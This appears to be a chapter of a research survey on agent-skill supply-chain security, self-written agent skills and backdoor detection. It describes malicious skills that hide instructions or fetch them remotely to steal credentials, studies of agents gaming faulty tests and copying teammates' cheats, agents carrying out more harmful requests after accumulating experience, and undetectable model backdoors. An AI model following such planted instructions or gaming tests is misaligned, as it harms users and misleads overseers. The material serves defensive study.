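A written skill is a folder. Its main file begins with a name and a short description, which help the agent decide when to use the skill. The rest of the file contains instructions, which the agent adds to the text it is working from when it uses the skill. These may tell it to read other documents in the folder or run a script. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that such scripts run on the user's computer with all of the user's privileges, whereas a tool server's code runs on separately administered machines.

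A skill can do harm without containing a script. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step is to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. An antivirus program would find no harmful code in the skill's folder because there is none. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, found scripts in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub but in only 12% to 16% of those from three other sources, where most skills are therefore just text.

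A careful reader would notice the upload step in the spreadsheet skill. But a skill works only if the agent follows it, and agents are not good at choosing which instructions to follow. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) cites tests in which agents were susceptible to hostile instructions hidden in a skill's secondary files. The reader also has to know which tools the agent may use. The host software decides this, so the same text can have different powers in different installations, as Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party*.

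### Permissions that do not restrict

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 listings from ClawHub and a second registry, SkillsMP, in July and August 2026. They describe installing a skill as granting it authority but no new privileges. The skill can direct the agent but can't access anything the agent couldn't already access. The risk is still serious if the agent can open its user's files, passwords and email.

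Half of the listings contained evidence that they could run commands on the computer. About a third could read files, slightly fewer could change files or use the network, and 13% could use passwords or other credentials. The 397 listings that could use both credentials and the network had the combination a thief would need. These capabilities don't imply bad intent, since a skill that books meetings also needs a password and a network connection.

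The skill format has a field that looks like a list of permissions, but it works the other way round. An author can list tools that the agent may use without asking for confirmation. Tools that are missing from the list remain available. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header used the field at all, and 59% of those left out something that the skill could do. Such an omission misleads a reviewer, but the agent will still ask the user before it uses the missing tool. Overstatement does more direct harm, and 39% listed tools that the skill did not appear to need, so the user lost a warning for nothing. (Some listings did both.)

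Makers of phone apps tend to do the opposite and request more permissions than they need. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to phones blocking whatever an app has not requested, which gives developers a reason to list everything. Nothing similar stops a skill from using access it has not requested.

### Changes after approval

In June 2026 a security firm published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill passed every check, the firm changed the content at that address, according to Hoppe (2026) in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. Hoppe notes that the firm sells security products. The scanners had read the skill correctly, and the file they approved stayed the same. As with Thompson's compiler, clean source gave no assurance about what would run.

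Honest developers use the same arrangement for convenience. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, an audit for the security company Snyk by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, describes a skill for the website Moltbook that downloads its instructions again each time it runs. Whoever controls the website can therefore change the behaviour of every agent that has the skill. Snyk found remote content of this kind in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and in 21% of the skills it had confirmed as malicious.

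Changes can also come through ordinary software that a skill depends on. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 listings with such dependencies, and 99% of these listings did not specify an exact version for at least one of them, so a later installation might bring in different code. An outsider may also be able to replace the skill itself, because some registries only point to a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose repositories an outsider could have taken over. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to protect the skills and told the registries.

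In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads. (That need not mean 1.7 million victims, because publishers can inflate download counts, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn.)

A skill that fetches its instructions is harder to vet than downloaded model weights. A backdoor in a model is already there when the adopter tests it, even if the tests miss it, whereas the skill may contain nothing harmful until its supplier changes the instructions.

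### What the audits counted

OpenClaw became popular quickly in early 2026, and ClawHub grew with it. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings in March and 65,175 in June. Attackers were already using the registry at the start of February, when the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills and found that 341 were malicious (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). All but six came from what appeared to be a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and the like, and led users to install programs that stole passwords.

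Several larger audits followed. Liu and colleagues had collected the skills they studied in January from two registries, SkillsMP and skills.rest. *MalSkills* (2026) tested a new detector on about 150,000 skills from seven registries.

| Audit | Date (2026) | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | 98,380 skills, two registries | Pattern search, then a test run, then human review | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
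| Koi | February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Audit with an AI agent, findings validated by a researcher | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | February | 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub | Language models and fixed rules, some findings confirmed by hand | 76 malicious (1.9%), 534 with a critical flaw (13.4%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March | 238,180 skills, three registries and GitHub | Comparison of the registries' own scanners | 6.0% to 46.8% flagged, depending on the registry |
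| *MalSkills* | March | About 150,000 skills, seven registries | New detector, then human review | 620 flagged, 400 malicious (0.27%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | July and August | 6,309 skills, two registries | Reading by a language model, then a test run | 206 rated malicious (3.3%), 132 suspicious (2.1%) |

The results range from about one skill in 600 to almost half, largely because the audits counted different things. A skill that stores the user's password in an unprotected file is flawed, while one that sends it to a thief is malicious, but a scanner may flag both. It may also flag a skill that is neither. Yang and colleagues describe a scanner that blocked a telephone service's skill for sending a key back to the service that had issued it, which is how the user logs in.

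People easily confuse flawed skills with malicious ones. In Snyk's audit, 1,467 skills had a less severe problem, such as careless password handling, but Holzbauer and colleagues cite an earlier Snyk post with "1467 Malicious Payloads" in its title. The confirmed number of malicious payloads was 76. This is a minimum because the researchers did not have time to review every flagged skill by hand, according to Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026).

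Researchers disagree about which skills count as malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and agreed about only 95. They judged 34 to be harmless and the rest to be risky or unclear. About a third of the threats in Pandey and colleagues' sample were hacking tools published openly as skills, which a security tester might install on purpose.

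Copies inflate some of the counts too. One attacker was responsible for 54% of Liu and colleagues' cases. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills from public registries, but only 193 remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates. A count of listings shows how likely users are to run into a malicious one, but it is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, but the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a statement by Cisco that the campaign had planted more than 800 skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". 800 skills would be 20% of a registry of 4,000, so the percentage probably combines a later count with an earlier total.

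Many of these figures come from companies with something to sell, and a company that sells scanners has little reason to define danger narrowly. Koi's post promotes its own scanner, Snyk recommends its own, and Pandey and colleagues disclose that three of them are affiliated with the company that built the scanner they used. The counts aren't necessarily wrong. Koi published the names of the skills, and the registries removed all 157 skills reported by Liu and colleagues, who are academics.

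### Checking the flags

Three skill registries, each using different scanners, flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Holzbauer and colleagues doubted that almost half of ClawHub could be malicious. When they ran the same scanner, made by Cisco, on skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh, it flagged 16.7% and 14.0%. Most of the gap between those two registries therefore came from the difference in scanners.

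The scanners also disagreed about individual skills. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 skills were flagged by all five.

The researchers then took cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own language model had rated as dangerous, and had a model compare each skill with the rest of its GitHub repository. A command that deletes files, for example, is less alarming in a project for cleaning up disks. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) were in repositories that still looked suspicious.

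This is good evidence that most flags are false alarms, but 0.52% is not the share of skills that are malicious. The comparison mainly tested whether the repository around a skill looked legitimate, and an attacker can copy a legitimate project and change one file. It also left out ClawHub, where the best-known attacks took place, because skills there have no repository to compare. Two people checked 18 of the repositories by hand and thought all of them were harmless, but that result is compatible with up to about 15% of the repositories being malicious.

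### After the registries began screening

In response to the February reports, ClawHub added automatic screening and blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two installed programs that stole data, a third had evaded the scanners, and the other two used agents to make money for the skills' publishers. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts. Unit 42 did not report how many skills it had examined, so the share that were malicious is unknown. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi.

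One of the two money-making skills gave financial advice. It fetched a list of recommended products from its publisher's website, so the publisher could change them at any time, and it required the agent to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. The user received advice that served the publisher, even though the skill stole no passwords and broke into no systems.

Other studies confirm that screening misses some malicious skills. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already screened their listings. In late November, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported a campaign that had been running since July. One of its skills had passed three security scans and was still on Skills.sh.

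By the autumn, ClawHub was running three scanners, one each from NVIDIA, the Chinese company Tencent and its own developers. Skills.sh also used three. It is less clear whether SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, scans them. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for it, but Pandey and colleagues report that its documentation says skills are scanned at installation.

Yang and colleagues collected the scan reports for about 85,000 ClawHub skills and found that 45.8% had a warning against installation from NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector. Users who see that warning on nearly half of skills will probably learn to ignore it.

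### Reading by people and by models

Few people seem to read what they install, or at least few leave any sign of it. In June, 78% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments. Yet careful reading is an effective check. Pandey and colleagues randomly selected 140 listings their system had rated harmless, and reviewers read every file. They found no threats, so probably at most about 2% of the listings rated harmless were threats.

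A registry can't have someone read every skill it lists. At 15 minutes a skill, one person working full time would need about eight years to read ClawHub's 65,175 listings, but someone who wants to install five skills could read them all in 75 minutes.

Language models read much faster than people. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, and the table gives some of the results. Three of the scanners in the table can use different language models, and Cisco's can also work from fixed rules alone.

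| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | None | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

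Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner cut the share of missed skills from 64% to 5%. The best overall result came from skill-vetter, a written skill with instructions for a programming agent on how to review other skills. Each review with Qwen3.6 cost about a tenth of a cent, but no registry was using skill-vetter.

As with adapters, false alarms would far outnumber real detections in a large registry. If 200 of 100,000 skills were malicious, roughly the share that Liu and colleagues found, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would catch 186 of them but also block about 6,300 harmless skills, so only one blocked skill in 35 would be malicious.

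Skill-vetter's mistakes were often errors of judgement. Across three language models, it missed malicious skills 177 times, and in 151 of these cases the model identified the threat but dismissed it as harmless or outside its task. The false alarms came mostly from treating a sensitive action, such as reading a password, as suspicious without considering whether the skill needed to do so. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address both problems, which improved its average score in eight of nine tests.

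Results on the live registry look less encouraging. Xiong and Zhang asked two people to review 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, and weighted the answers to represent a pool of 276. ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, had flagged 25%, and a rule-based scanner 22%. A skill that deserves a closer look need not be malicious, so this test is stricter than Yang and colleagues' and their figures are not comparable. But a clean scan is weak evidence of safety, since the reviewers wanted a closer look at 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

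### Test runs, isolation and least permission

Another way to check a skill is to run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it. Liu and colleagues did this with 4,287 skills that their pattern search had picked out, and planted fake passwords that a malicious skill might steal. Only 762 did anything suspicious, few enough for people to review.

A test run can miss hidden behaviour, just as a test of a model can miss a backdoor. Half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' study could run commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. Reading the files flagged 303 listings as threats and running the skills flagged 44, but only 11 listings were in both groups.

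Isolation can also continue after installation. An agent that works in a sandbox with no valuable files, no stored passwords and a restricted network connection can do little damage, whatever instructions its skills contain. The great advantage over scanning is that nobody has to recognise a bad skill. Three of Pandey and colleagues' test runs, for example, included attempts to send data out, but their sandbox had no open connection to the outside.

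Least permission applies the same idea to each task, giving the agent only the access it needs at that moment. For the 397 listings that could use both credentials and the network, withholding either would close the obvious route for stealing a password. In practice this is difficult if the skill needs to run commands, because a command can do almost anything the user can. The format also has no way to declare that a skill uses credentials, and four proposals to add such declarations were still open in the autumn. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, has a new list of the top ten risks of agent skills, but several of its remedies rely on a list of permissions that the format does not yet provide.

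Little is known about how much these measures reduce harm in everyday use. *Agent Skill Security* found no common method for measuring a skill's security from its admission to a registry through its later changes. Some harms need no forbidden access. The financial adviser that Unit 42 found could have worked inside a strict sandbox, as long as the agent could reach the publisher's website and talk to its user. Local isolation also has no effect on what a tool server does with the data it receives.

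### Known publishers and fixed versions

Almost every ClawHub listing names an owner, but how reliable that name is depends on how the site checks publishers' identities. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory require publishers to log in through GitHub. Skills.sh doesn't, and it adds a skill to its index when somebody downloads it with the site's own program. Impostors have exploited weak identification. Koi found 29 malicious skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own, and *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported a related problem with publisher names.

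A digital signature would let the adopter's software confirm that a skill came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody had altered it since it was signed. That should stop most impostors and strangers who take over an abandoned repository. It would not stop a publisher who was dishonest from the start. None of the audits measured how many attacks signatures would have prevented. Popularity is not a substitute for signatures, since Pandey and colleagues found threats in 5.8% of the least popular group of skills on SkillsMP and 6.6% of the most popular.

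Keeping to one version protects against later changes by anyone, including the original publisher. The adopter records a *hash*, a short code calculated from the files, which changes if any file changes, and refuses to run any copy whose hash differs. In *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*, Underhill (2026) likewise recommends turning off automatic updates and checking installed skills for changes. But security fixes then no longer arrive automatically, so somebody has to review and install each update.

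A hash covers only the files in the folder, so it would have stayed the same throughout the June experiment, in which the firm changed a web page and not the skill. To get the full benefit, an adopter has to fix the versions of all the software the skill depends on and replace any link to further instructions with a copy of the text. This isn't possible for a tool that runs on its vendor's server, so the adopter has to trust the vendor for as long as the agent uses the tool.

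## Skills and tools that an agent writes for itself

In this form of relearning, an agent works out a procedure, saves it as text or code and reuses it later, so it doesn't need an outside publisher. The saved skill is as easy to read as an imported one, but it can still be wrong, and whatever the agent read while writing it may have influenced it.

### How an agent builds a library

An early example is *Voyager* (2023), which used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes Voyager's three agents. A curriculum agent chose a task that suited the player's surroundings and possessions, an action agent wrote code to carry it out, and a critic agent checked the result. The critic might point out that the player had too little iron for a sword. Voyager retried failed tasks with the critic's comments and stored successful programs in a library for later tasks to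 use or build on. It could also use the library in a new Minecraft world.

A program that the critic wrongly approves can cause errors in every later task that uses it. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough check. One agent attempts a task with a skill, and a second agent reads the record of the attempt, looks for the action that caused a failure and writes one or two revised skills. The second agent tests the revisions and sends them to a reviewer that has not seen its reasoning. The reviewer rejects any revision that makes no substantive change, is unusable or is never used.

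The instructions for improving skills are themselves a skill, and the system improves them in the same way. Tao and colleagues kept the scoring out of the system's reach so that it could not tamper with its scores. On average, the system read 8.7 million tokens and wrote 66,000 to produce one finished skill, whereas importing a skill takes a single download.

### Self-written and human-written skills

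*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared human-written skills with skills that agents wrote for themselves, using 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering. Each task came with human-written skills and an automatic test. When testing self-written skills, the researchers had an agent write skills for the task without solving it, then had a new session of the same agent attempt the task with only those skills.

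| Tasks passed | No skill | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three models did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined some of the runs and found that the agent often ignored the skills in the second session. In other runs it relied on them too much. One task was to calculate the mass of a scanned object, and the agent's skill wrongly stated that the scan was in millimetres. The answer was off by a factor of about 1,000, although every other step was correct. The human-written skill for the same task warned against that assumption.

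The main problem seems to be that the agents had not tested these skills. Tao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks, and it passed 45.5% with no skill and 42.9% with skills it had written in one pass. It passed 60.7% with skills that their system had tested and revised, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills. The human-written skills did better in some fields, including cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%), though each of these fields has fewer than ten tasks.

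Both studies probably overstate how much a typical human-written skill helps. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and supplied the right skills with each task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when the agent had to pick the useful skills from among others or search for them in a collection of 34,000.

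Testing and revising skills requires a reliable automatic test, which many kinds of work don't have. Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing finished skills before deployment, because an agent may start using one without asking its user.

### Making a tool or fetching one

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents reuse tools they have made and whether agents notice malicious code in tools from outside.

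In the first experiment, an agent received 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. In the second task, a careless tool could do damage, for example by letting an archive place files outside the chosen folder. In the second experiment, the researchers made 371 samples by adding malicious code to copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools.

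| Model | Unsafe when reusing its own tool | Own tool contained a flaw | Refused malicious outside code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 0.27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 2.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 2.70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 7.28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 4.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | not tested |
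| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | not tested | 0.27% |

On average, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the cases involving tools they had written. In nearly half of these cases the tool was sound, but the agent skipped a check that the new task required. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. It later used the same tool on medical records, where the remaining ages and postcodes could identify patients.

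The table doesn't show whether making a tool is safer than fetching one. All the outside code was malicious, unlike most code on GitHub, and the researchers chose each pair of tasks to expose a particular kind of flaw. The possible harm also differs, because a flaw in a self-made tool usually matters only when a harmful input reaches it, while malicious code may act as soon as it runs.

Telling the agent to check outside code for safety raised the refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both still did not refuse almost a third of the malicious samples, but these models are now old, and current ones may do better.

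### Rewriting a dependency

Human programmers face the same choice with *dependencies*, the outside packages that a program needs to run. On 24 March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to AI models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, reports that the package had over 95 million downloads a month, and that two of its versions stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, the attack was part of a campaign that had spread through several developer tools.

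The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy responded that programmers should rely less on packages and have a language model write simple functions instead. Software engineers traditionally regard dependencies as good, but *litellm Supply Chain Attack* reports his view that "this has to be re-evaluated". The argument is strongest when a program needs only one small function from a large package. The developer can then read all of the new code, and nobody can change it through a package update.

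But generated code has flaws of its own. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, had language models write small programs that check whether an agent's actions are safe. More than 20% of the programs had security flaws at first, and the share reached 50% for GPT-4o on tasks with internet-connected devices. An audit by a separate agent helped considerably. For programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, it cut the share of flawed programs from 44.78% to 8.20%. (Another language model judged which programs were flawed, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

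These figures, like those from Shao and colleagues, come without comparable figures for established packages that do the same jobs. A popular package has many users who might find a flaw, and its maintainers can fix it for everyone. A generated function may have one reader or none, and no one will send its owner a security warning. But a compromised package release can reach every user who updates, whereas an attacker would have to find the flaw in each privately written function separately. This advantage of private functions shrinks if many developers ask the same model for the same function and get the same flaw.

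Keeping to a fixed earlier version would also have protected against an attack like the one on LiteLLM, without any rewriting.

### What an agent learns from its tasks

A self-written skill can contain something harmful from the task on which the agent learned it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a programming agent for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and tells the agent to save the script as standard practice. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the project's usual scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again. Without the saved skill, it would have handled the second request safely.

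Mao and colleagues tested this with 25 series of tasks. In each series, the agent did nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, alternating between three of one kind and three of the other. It then did three more harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only the skill library from its earlier work. The researchers tried 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all with the same language model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. On average, the agents did something harmful in 13.1% of the final tasks, compared with 1.5% when all the earlier tasks were harmless.

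Few users would give an agent as many malicious tasks as harmless ones, but a few malicious tasks are enough to raise the rate of harm. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks raised it by 19 percentage points, and the next six raised it by only 6 more points.

Checking skills both when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them reduced the harm. For the agent OpenClaw, the rate of harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of final tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version of the check, designed to preserve the useful parts of each skill, the rate of harm was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of final tasks.

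Experience from harmless tasks can also make an agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect notes from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 50% of these requests with the notes and 37% without them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23% with them and 17% without. In a similar experiment, extra instructions of the same length had almost no effect, so the length of the notes was not the cause. The researchers explain the increase by noting that the notes describe how to complete tasks and never when to refuse one. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

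(This is compatible with the 1.5% that Mao and colleagues measured, since their final tasks were all harmless and gave the agent nothing to refuse.)

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from a success. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its behaviour on the test questions suddenly became much less safe.

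### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can pick up bad habits from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

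Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated, for example by making the program return the wrong answer that the test expected. In teams, agents could also read a file of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

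The agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission, but it also showed them a method that worked when every honest program had failed. Both explanations seem partly right. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so the approval had some effect, but most agents copied the cheat even after it was withdrawn. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

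An agent's own past work had almost as much influence as a teammate's. When the file presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it presented the same cheat as a teammate's. An agent that consults its own library could therefore repeat an old cheat without any outside influence.

Every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment copied the idea but wrote its own code, so looking for copied code would not reliably reveal where a cheat came from. A provenance record for a self-written skill should therefore include both which agent wrote it and what that agent had read.

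The cheating did not always carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was small (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, yet all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Ordinary notes may pass on cheating less readily than the skill libraries that Mao and colleagues tested, which are meant to preserve procedures.

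Models differ in how readily they copy a cheat, and the differences are not consistent across studies. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite for two earlier models from the same developers. The researchers trained small models that learned to cheat, then showed those models' programs to other models as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted one kind of cheat in 51.5% to 84.9% of its programs, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 adopted it in less than 1%. The cheats differed between the two studies, so a model that resists one kind may still copy another.

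Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary teams. They do suggest that it is better to intervene before a cheat is marked as accepted in the file. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not been marked as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Vaid recommends that a system accept a program only after it also passes tests that the agents cannot see.

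## What inspection can and cannot establish

However a system gains a skill, the people adopting it can run the result, examine its weights, have someone investigate it, or check where it came from. Running the result is the most common check, and a short calculation shows how much this can establish.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose that a hidden behaviour appears on a fraction *p* of the inputs from which a tester draws. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

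(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If the behaviour appears on one input in a million, a tester who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million tests. A service that handled ten million similar requests a day would show the behaviour about ten times a day.

By the same formula, if *n* tests find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that the behaviour appears on fewer than about 3/*n* of inputs of the kind tested. This is enough to rule out a common fault, but it holds only for that kind of input, and only if the tester would recognise the behaviour.

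Since only the product *pn* matters, making the behaviour ten times as likely on each test helps as much as running ten times as many tests. A tester who found inputs on which the behaviour appears one time in a hundred would need about 300 tests instead of three million. Such inputs are hard to find without knowing what the behaviour is.

Inspection is easier because many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their triggers, as those in Lelle's adapters did. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried incomplete versions of a five-token trigger on models from three families. In a small Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi models were less sensitive.

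*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to rank test prompts by how suspicious they are. The researchers fine-tune a clean reference model until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run other prompts through both models and examine those on which the activations differ most.

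One of their suspect models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts, the method scored 0.78 for this backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with a fixed trigger phrase, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string. The method needs a pool that contains a prompt close to the trigger. In this study, a language model wrote the pool without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

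Testers increasingly let another model choose the inputs. In a tool called Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario, the model under test responds, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for reward hacking depended heavily on what the auditor was given to read. With one pair of models, giving the auditor a real software project as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. With another pair, giving it records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's summary produced most of this kind of increase. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor's scenarios were unsuitable.

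Compressing a model after testing can also change its behaviour, as Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. The tests therefore have to cover the version that will be deployed.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases, an adopter who has a model's weights cannot determine by analysis whether it contains a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications the company has not seen, but the company may have kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details.

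In their definition, a backdoor comes with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can take any input and alter it slightly so that the model's answer flips. Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h*′ a backdoored one. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every efficient test *D* that does not use the key, the difference

|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1]|

is negligible. Here *D* = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor, and "efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of that size. In other words, the test does essentially no better than guessing. Unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor, just as it could break ordinary encryption.

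The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see. In the *black-box* version, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. This version applies to every training method for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), which digital signatures also require. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But someone who read the weights might notice the mechanism.

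In the *white-box* version, the tester has all the weights and the training data but still can't detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of small network with a single hidden layer. One proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, which is also assumed in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The other assumes it is hard to find a planted cluster of connections in a large random network. For the lattice-based backdoor, the supplier can run exactly the training algorithm the client asked for on the client's data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

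No scanner can therefore certify every model as clean, because such a scanner would also break widely trusted cryptography. But the white-box proof concerns how well a skilled and hostile supplier could hide a backdoor at best. It doesn't cover the large networks behind language models, and it doesn't imply that ordinary backdoors are this well hidden.

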